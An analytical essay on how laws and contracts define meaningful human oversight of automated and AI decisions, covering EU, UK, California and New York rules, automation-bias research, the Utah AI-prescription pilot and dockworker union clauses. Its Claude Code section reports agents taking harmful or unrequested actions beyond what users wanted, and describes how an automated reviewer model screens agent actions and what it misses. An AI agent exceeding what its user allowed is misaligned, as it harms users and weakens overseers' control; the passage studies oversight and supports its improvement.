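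Under the agency's definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who only glances at red candidates would fail the second condition. A junior employee who studies every file but needs a supervisor's permission to disagree with the software would fail the third. Unlike Article 14, the California test requires the reviewer to carry out the analysis, not just be able to do it.

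The agency narrowed the wording openly, after public consultation, so the change was not hollowing out. Hollowing out could happen later, if businesses claim that reviewers analyse files they barely open. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions that cover it. They must then give people notice, information and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

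### Who applies the definition

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" discretionary decision-making. Employers using such software must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

| Law | Deciding words | First judged by | Who can complain |
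|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "Solely" | The organisation making the decision | The person affected, to a regulator or a court |
| UK 2025 Act | "Meaningful human involvement" | The organisation, subject to any ministerial regulations | The person affected, to the organisation, the ICO or a court |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "High-risk" for coverage, "effectively" for compliance | The provider | Any person or organisation with grounds, to a market surveillance authority |
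| California rules | "Substantially replace" | The business | Consumers, to the agency or the state attorney general, but they cannot sue under these rules |
| New York City Local Law 144 | "Substantially assist or replace" | The employer | Candidates and others, to the city's consumer and worker protection department |

Under all five laws, the organisation itself first decides whether the duty applies to it. Dock employers also make the first judgement, but a union steward who sees the work every day can object at once and take the dispute to an arbitrator. A rejected job candidate sees only the outcome and not how the decision was made.

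The AI Act goes furthest in letting others complain. The European Commission's *Recital 170* extends the right to "any natural or legal person", which would include a union. But *Article 85* only requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their monitoring, and until December 2027 most complaints about oversight will concern duties that do not yet apply. *Article 86* also gives people a right to an explanation of harmful decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. This right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automation, so a company cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

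### New York's missing audits

New York's city department narrowed the law in rules it adopted in 2023. Under these rules, software substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a score 40 per cent of the weight is covered if three other criteria get 20 per cent each, but not if an interview gets the other 60 per cent. Few managers assign such percentages, so an employer can often describe its process in whichever way suits it.

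For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13.

Many of the missing audits could have an innocent explanation. An employer may not use such software, or may use it only for jobs outside the city. It may let software sort applications while its recruiters give more weight to other factors, which the rules allow. Some employers could have sent notices directly to candidates instead of posting them on a website. But an employer could also have called its software advisory while recruiters followed it almost automatically, or added a nominal reviewer to stay outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these two kinds of employer apart. Wright and colleagues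 call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit does not show that anyone broke the law.

Nearly all the audits they did find reported that each group's selection rate was at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. A lower rate is a common warning sign of discrimination. The software may be fair, or employers with poor results may have decided, perhaps on legal advice, that the law did not apply to them. A bad audit could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, whereas the city's penalty for a first violation is at most $500.

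The New York State Comptroller (2025), the state's auditor, examined how the city enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, a large difference for a review of mostly public material. Some of these may not be violations, since the auditors could not always tell whether a company's software was covered either.

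The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. A candidate who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved, so the employers most likely to be breaking the law are the least likely to attract complaints. Candidates who did suspect it might not have reached the department. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 line never got through to it.

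## Experiments and field studies of human overseers

Laws on automated decisions are mostly based on the assumption that a person with enough competence and authority will catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared that assumption with the research then available. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, fourteen emphasized officials' discretion to depart from the software, and seven specified "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these policies called for.

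Officials with full discretion often used it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected an algorithm's advice, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green doubted that requiring "meaningful" review would help, because judges already had the authority to disagree and training only partly reduces people's deference to machines.

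Green also argued that an oversight requirement can do harm by letting an agency adopt software it does not trust and then blame the employee who was supposed to check it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thought part of the problem was unavoidable, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. He proposed that agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use the software.

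Green summarised the research without pooling its results, and not all of it supported his argument. He noted that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of their algorithm's errors. He also left open the extent to which better design could improve oversight.

### What a person adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resembled an approval step. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

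Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 74 papers | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
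| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

AI clearly helped people, but an organisation that adds a reviewer to a system that could run without one needs to know whether the person helps the AI. In the 2024 analysis, that depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed either one alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

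Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, which was four percentage points worse than the AI alone. People classified bird photographs with 81 per cent accuracy on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

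The details of the 2026 results are less certain. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division of labour caused the difference.

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting a machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some of them randomly given access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with access and 74 per cent for those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, but physicians who could consult it got very little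 of that advantage.

Average accuracy measures only part of an overseer's value. A reviewer who introduces many small mistakes but prevents one disaster may be well worth having. An organisation may also want a person who is accountable for the decision, and neither analysis measured accountability.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

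Those figures compare good advice with bad, and do not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. Both effects come from relying on the machine, so an employer that simply told reviewers to trust it less would lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

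Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on subjects they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise does not always prevent the bias.

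A randomised trial with real patients was more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists copied the assessments of a chatbot that had interviewed patients beforehand. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the comparison did not measure how doctors responded to known errors, so it does not show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

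### Time, explanations and biased advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, participants adopted wrong advice about as often with a time limit as without one, but it harmed their performance more under the limit. They also gave the AI's answer more weight when time was short. Researchers usually measure this weight by how far a person moves towards the advice. Someone who first estimates 20 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 35 has moved three-quarters of the way. AI help also reduced the general loss of accuracy under time pressure, so a hurried reviewer may do better with AI than without it on most cases, but make larger errors when the AI is wrong.

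The evidence conflicts on whether explanations help, though lawmakers often expect them to. Green cited experiments in which explanations made people more willing to follow wrong recommendations. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. One possible reason for the difference is that generative models write explanations that are easier to check, but the experiments may differ in some other way. The subject of the explanation could matter too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made participants' parole decisions fairer.

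Without such help, reviewers may pass on a machine's discrimination. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people working alone chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When an AI favoured one race, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90 per cent of the time, though that is the largest effect and the average may have been much lower. Still, an employer who tested these people without the software would have found no bias and had little reason to doubt them as a safeguard.

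Some changes to the procedure seem to help. Green pointed to experiments in which people made a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's answer. This protects their independent judgement, but they must still do the whole task themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they receive training in AI, although its own simulation showed signs of over-reliance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI that they knew was usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give them useful assistance.

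### A second per claim

Experiments make people look at each case, but overseers at work may not. ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described a system at the US health insurer. Software flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna would not pay for given the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

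Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were rejected could still have to pay the bill.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the average is strong evidence that the doctors did not study most of these cases individually. It is much weaker evidence of how many denials were wrong. If the software only checked whether two codes matched, it may usually have been right, and the doctors may have had little medical judgement to exercise. In that case, their signatures added almost nothing to accuracy.

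### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can ask for approval far more often than a benefits system or a hiring tool. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

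A high approval rate does not by itself show that users approve commands without scrutiny, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. Similarly, a loan officer may nearly always agree with credit scores because the scores are accurate. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, which is stronger evidence about their oversight. They evidently do push back when the agent asks one substantial question about the direction of the work, though they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger.

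Anthropic also tested attention directly, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

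The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic sells the product, so it also had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. Its data from real use also favour the automated reviewer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

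As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises a February 2026 study by Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and users with at least 750 sessions more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had, according to a passage from the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

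On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewer is a separate AI model that looks at the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it cannot influence the reviewer's decision. Routine actions go ahead without review. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. OpenAI's Codex can also send some approval requests to a reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

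This openly replaces human approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. In an earlier test, the reviewer let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted. It usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users can easily settle that question because they gave the instructions. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all his own coding but checks each code review that Claude writes for him when the work involves other teams.

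### How many errors approval stops

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 (0.5 per cent) are dangerous. At the testers' overall detection rate of 13.6 per cent, a reviewer would stop about seven of the 50.

The table compares this with other arrangements. The times per action (five seconds, one minute and five minutes) and the careful reviewer's 80 per cent detection rate are assumptions. The other rates come from Anthropic's tests. In the last row, the automated reviewer catches 83 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless ones, and a person then decides correctly on everything it blocks.

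| Arrangement | Reviewer's time | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds on every action | 14 hours | 7 | 43 |
| The same, by someone late in a long session | 14 hours | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| One minute on every action | 167 hours | 40 | 10 |
| Automated reviewer, then five minutes on each blocked action | 7 hours | 41 or 42 | 8 or 9 |

A nominal approval step takes nearly two working days and lets through 43 of the 50 dangerous actions. Careful review stops 33 more but takes about four and a half extra hours for each additional action stopped. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on the harm prevented. It would be worthwhile to prevent the deletion of a company's database, but not to prevent a mistake that takes a minute to undo.

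In the last arrangement, the person works only seven hours and judges about 81 actions, roughly half of them dangerous. This uses their attention much better than searching for one bad action in 200. But nobody sees the eight or nine dangerous actions that the software misses, and the result depends on the software performing as well in practice as in the test.

If reviewers never reject a harmless action, the hurried reviewer approves 99.93 per cent of actions and a perfect one approves 99.5 per cent. An auditor who saw only these rates could not tell which reviewer was paying attention without knowing how many actions were dangerous. The organisation can find out by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, or by having someone carefully recheck a sample of the approved actions.

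### Utah's planned reduction in review

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that reduces human review in stages. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The pilot excludes severe acne, and the AI must choose from preapproved plans that use only topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

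Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, reports that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions and that the final check covers a 10 per cent sample each month plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events.

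The parties announced this reduction in advance and tied it to results, so it is not hollowing out. An earlier Utah pilot for renewing existing prescriptions took a similar approach with more cases. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

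The targets for the acne pilot are less demanding than they sound. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations, so the company could meet the 95 per cent target even if agreement fell slightly. Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate if physicians see the AI's choice before forming their own view. A group of 100 patients is too small to reliably reveal uncommon harm. If one patient in 100 suffered a serious adverse event, a group that size would have no such events about 37 per cent of the time. The middle stage is more informative because, with 500 patients, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

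Reviewing a sample of prescriptions afterwards serves a different purpose from approving each one beforehand. A physician who checks a random 10 per cent will miss most individual mistakes, and will see the rest only after the patient has the medicine. But if the AI makes ten similar mistakes, the physician has a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and the company can then look for the others. This may be sensible for a mild cream and a treatable rash, but it would be much harder to defend for a drug that could seriously injure someone with the first dose.

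The state also kept some protections that do not depend on a reviewer's attention. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to find mistakes even after most of the checking stops. The agreement also allows changes to the safety protocol if all parties sign them, so the state and the company could speed up the reduction in checking or reverse it.

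## How far the dock evidence applies to AI oversight

Dock contracts and AI oversight rules both keep a person in work that a machine could do alone, but usually for different reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a lawmaker might want the person to fill. In a corrective role, the person improves the system's decisions. In a "warm body" role, the person is there to preserve a job, and how well they do it hardly matters. A person may also be there to explain a decision to whoever it affects, to slow a fast system down or to take the blame.

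### Jobs and errors

Most dock clauses are closer to the warm-body role. The standby workers of the 1950s met the rules just by being present, and the income guarantee of 1960 paid longshoremen even when machines had reduced their work. Neither arrangement would help a loan applicant, who needs someone to notice that a credit score is wrong. The studies of automated terminals count jobs and hours but not the errors that the remaining workers catch, so the dock record cannot show whether human review works.

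A clause may protect a worker who adds to costs without improving safety. Crootof and colleagues point out that saving doctors' jobs is a poor result if the doctors then injure more patients. They also warn that professions often present a wish to keep their jobs as a concern about errors. The ITF, the dockers' international federation, has an obvious interest in arguing that only people can deal with variables such as weather and damaged containers, though it may be right.

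Removing human review can make outcomes worse. Michigan used an automated benefits system to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers added. Human review was still a poor safeguard, because almost half of the reviewed accusations were wrong.

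Unions also agreed to much of what happened on the docks. A Rotterdam agreement reprinted by the ITF closely resembles the 2008 West Coast clause accepting robots. In it, the union and APM Terminals acknowledge that new technology is replacing port work, "including operational, managing and monitoring work". When a union has accepted that machines will take over some of the monitoring, a later fall in human involvement is part of a bargain. People who apply for loans or jobs have made no such bargain, and nobody has compensated them for a less careful review.

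### Old words and new machines

The comparison is stronger for how people interpret these rules. "Devoid of human interaction" and "meaningful human involvement" both had to describe a person's part in systems that did not exist yet. The first to apply either phrase is usually an organisation that saves money if the person's part is small. Its cheapest way to comply is to keep a visible act, such as holding a joystick or clicking a button, and let software make the decision.

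The purposes of dock staffing rules and AI oversight also overlap more than the "warm-body" label suggests. The union branches that kept TraPac's automated yard shut in 2014 were objecting to collisions. The East Coast clerk who must check each truck against its appointment in real time is there to correct errors, whatever the union's motive for demanding the check.

Strong unions could not stop human tasks from shrinking, which is some reason to expect weakly enforced AI rules to do worse in disputes over what agreed words mean. In such disputes at Fremantle and Pier 400, an organised and well-informed union contested the employer's reading. The union lost at Fremantle and won only part of what it wanted at Pier 400. The same inference doesn't hold for tasks that the unions sold.

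Different wording might have changed the result at Fremantle. A German agreement between Hutchison Ports and the union ver.di defines automation as a machine working "completely or partly" without human participation. It lists remote-controlled gantry cranes and new software as examples, provided the change could affect 10 per cent of the workers concerned. Banks-Smith held that the Fremantle crane project was not automation, but it probably would have been under the German agreement.

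### Who notices and who can complain

Dockworkers' unions can enforce a clause partly because their members see who does the work. Under an AI oversight rule, the people whom the decisions affect and the employees who review those decisions might take the union's role in enforcement.

| Needed for enforcement | Dockworkers | People affected by an AI decision | Employees who review AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
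| Someone who notices | Members see who does the work | They see only the result | They see how little time each case gets |
| Information | Staffing data and, for some East Coast clerks, the software's own records | An explanation in some cases | Advance notice of high-risk workplace systems, under the EU AI Act once its duties apply |
| Standing to complain | The union can bring a grievance | Usually to a regulator, sometimes to a court | To an EU regulator, or through a union if they have one |
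| Someone to decide | A standing arbitrator or panel | A regulator or court | The same, unless their contract provides for arbitration |

The dockworkers' rights are weaker in practice than they look in the table. DP World may withhold "commercially sensitive or confidential information" from the union. The Maritime Executive reports that the Australian union cannot lawfully strike before its agreement expires in 2028. Enforcement can be slow, as in the dispute over nominations to DP World's panel and the delay of almost two years at Pier 400.

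Even so, no one in the other two columns has all four. Reviewers are best placed to know when a rule has become a formality, but they may have no union and could lose their jobs for complaining.

A union is also better at protecting jobs than accuracy. It has a strong reason to object when one operator takes over 12 cranes and 11 jobs disappear, but much less reason to report that its members approve requests without reading them. If an oversight rule is meant to prevent errors, someone with an interest in finding them, such as a consumer organisation, an insurer or an outside auditor, needs the right to see the records and complain.

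### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes another way a required human role can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in one of the main tanks, so the operators relied on a reading from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded too much water was flowing, so they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to stop the reactor. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran a front-page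 headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that the focus on them hid the choices of the plant's designers, managers and regulators.

Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case from 2017, when the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. The crew did not realise which station was steering, because the display showed this in very small type. The US Navy found the captain at fault, then committed almost half a billion dollars to fitting its destroyers with a modified version of the same navigation system.

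On the docks, a contract clause that saves a job can leave the worker open to blame for accidents they have little power to prevent. Suppose a contract requires one operator per crane, but software does nearly all the moving. The union has kept the job, but the operator may be blamed for a collision they had no real chance to stop.

Crootof and colleagues argue that an operator can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues for matching responsibility to what the arrangement lets the person do. It finds that failures are often outside the person's control, and that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

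### What dockworkers' unions want from AI rules

Dockworkers are becoming subject to automated decisions. According to the Australian union, DP World is testing AI software that would schedule dockers' work, a task administrative staff normally do. European unions have started to draft contract terms for such systems.

*No AI Without Us!* (Gallegos and Ten Berge, 2025) offers a model contract section for unions at the port of Rotterdam. The employer would give 45 days' notice before buying, testing, introducing or substantially changing an AI system, and would provide an assessment of its effects on jobs, skills and data. The union could hire its own experts at the employer's expense. A joint committee with equal numbers from each side would classify each system. If the committee found a system high-risk, for example because it assigns tasks or scores performance, the employer could introduce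 it only with the union's agreement. A system would be suspended immediately after a confirmed violation, and disputes unresolved after 30 days would go to binding arbitration.

These terms would give workers everything in the table's first column, but they are vaguer about what the human reviewer must do. They prohibit basing decisions about employment conditions "solely" on automated output and require "meaningful human review", but define neither term. An employer could repeat the arguments that companies have already made about "solely" and "meaningful" in data protection law. A yearly checklist partly makes up for this by requiring the committee to record whether workers challenged any decisions and whether the review changed the outcome.

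Gallegos and Ten Berge also want employers to pay for the data that workers produce. When an operator overrides a machine, a record of the override can help train the next version, which may need fewer operators. They compare this to training an apprentice without pay. Payment would compensate workers for some of the lost work but, like the container royalties, would not keep anyone involved in it. If the amount depended on the number of overrides, operators would also have a reason to make unnecessary ones.

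Under the model, a worker penalised for an algorithm's mistake must not be the one who answers for it. The ITF proposes that the law require companies to name an official responsible for the effects of their algorithms. A senior manager who controls staffing and purchasing would be a fairer choice than the operator. But if a company could name anyone, it could pick someone with no control and so create another moral crumple zone.

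Some dock agreements use numbers instead of vague adjectives such as "significant". In Belgium, an employer must give three months' notice of technology that involves at least half of an occupational category or 20 per cent of all workers. A number is easier to apply, but an employer could stay below it by dividing a large change into projects that each involve 19 per cent of workers.

### The employers' case for flexible terms

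Gallegos and Ten Berge call some of their proposals deliberately bold, and employers would resist many of them. The PMA (2019) told Los Angeles harbour commissioners that technology had helped West Coast ports grow and become more productive, "benefitting all sides". The Fremantle agreement commits both sides to aim for 30 container lifts per crane hour and to embrace "modern and flexible forms of work organisation". Banks-Smith was not surprised that DP World's operations director could not predict which jobs would last. If neither side can predict how the technology will develop, a detailed clause may protect the wrong task.

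What a precise term covers can also change over time. One trigger for a technology protocol at a Dutch bulk terminal is an investment of €453,780.21. That is almost exactly one million guilders, so the parties probably chose the figure before the euro replaced the guilder and then converted it. Inflation has since brought smaller projects within the protocol. The West Coast's minimum gang for loose cargo, by contrast, has come to cover less work.

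The employers' argument is even stronger for AI, because software changes faster than cranes. In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, an automated reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so a rule that kept people as the only reviewers would have preserved the less effective check.

A flexible term lets the party that saves money decide what it means. A rule could instead require a specific result, such as a review that catches a stated share of known errors, and leave the method open. The employer could then change its software and staffing freely, as long as someone independent could check the result.

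### Redrafting a weak clause

Suppose an online shop's AI agent handles refund requests under the rule "A human approves every refund the AI agent issues." The shop receives 2,000 requests a day, of which the agent would pay 1,600 and refuse 400. An employee could satisfy the rule in a little over two hours by clicking "approve" every five seconds. No person would review the 400 refusals.

> A reviewer decides every refund request after reading the customer's message and the order record, whether the agent proposes to pay or refuse it. The company gives no reviewer more than 30 requests an hour. Each reviewer decides at least 20 requests a week without seeing the agent's proposal. Reviewers may reject a proposal without anyone's permission, and the company takes responsibility for the outcome.

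The new task is the whole decision, because the Pier 400 panel protected clerks' claim to codes that other staff applied but did not decide whether that claim covers codes that an algorithm inserted. Including refusals increases the number of cases by a quarter.

The hourly limit fills a gap in the West Coast crew letter, which does not cap an automation clerk's workload. The limit is by far the most expensive change. Review now takes at least 67 hours a day, the work of about ten people. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, checking each request costs about 83 cents.

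Reviewers who decide some requests without the agent stay in practice at the full task, unlike remote crane operators who handle only the difficult lifts. But if the agent is more accurate than people, those requests will contain more mistakes, and some customers will be worse off.

The reviewer's authority to disagree follows California's rules. The shop will lose some money to careless or dishonest reviewers, and two customers with the same complaint may get different answers.

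A second revision is meant to keep the review from weakening over time.

> The company compares the review process with the one in use on 1 January 2027. If its changes since then have together cut the average review time by more than 10 per cent, it needs the agreement of the reviewers' representatives and a named consumer organisation. It gives both groups 45 days' notice before it buys, tests or substantially changes the agent. Each month it adds 100 test requests with deliberately wrong proposals and publishes how many the reviewers catch. If they catch fewer than 80, or the company breaks another term, it may not give the agent new tasks until it fixes the problem. An independent arbitrator decides disputes within 30 days.

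The fixed date prevents the gradual change that the Fremantle ruling left possible. Three successive cuts of 4 per cent would each look minor, but together they would pass the 10 per cent limit. A better screen that only displayed the order record faster would also pass the limit, and the parties would have to negotiate over a harmless improvement. The consumer organisation has a role because customers have no union, though someone would have to fund its work.

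An AI rule modeled on the current East Coast contract would require notice before purchase. A 45-day notice period is long for software, because a supplier that updated its model every month would release a new version before the notice for the previous one had run out. Urgent security repairs would need an exception, which a company could abuse.

The monthly tests are necessary because a hurried reviewer and a perfect one can have almost the same approval rate. The tests take only about three hours of reviewers' time, but they are also a form of employee monitoring. Gallegos and Ten Berge cite with approval a Swedish mining agreement that bans the use of workers' data for discipline. The shop could reduce that concern by publishing results for the team as a whole. Because the test is small, a team that catches 85 per cent of errors on average would score below 80 per cent by chance in about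 one month in 15.

The sanction is modelled on the West Coast penalty that bars an employer in breach from introducing new technology. It lets customers keep receiving refunds while the company corrects the problem. But it would not affect a company with no plans to expand its use of the agent, so a regulator might need to add a fine.

The shop could reasonably object that ten reviewers are too many for small refunds. A narrower rule might require human review only for requests above $200 and for refusals that the customer contests. If that came to 200 requests a day, one person could decide them in just under seven hours. The agent would decide the other 1,800, so the shop would have to tell those customers that software had made the decision and explain how to ask for a person.
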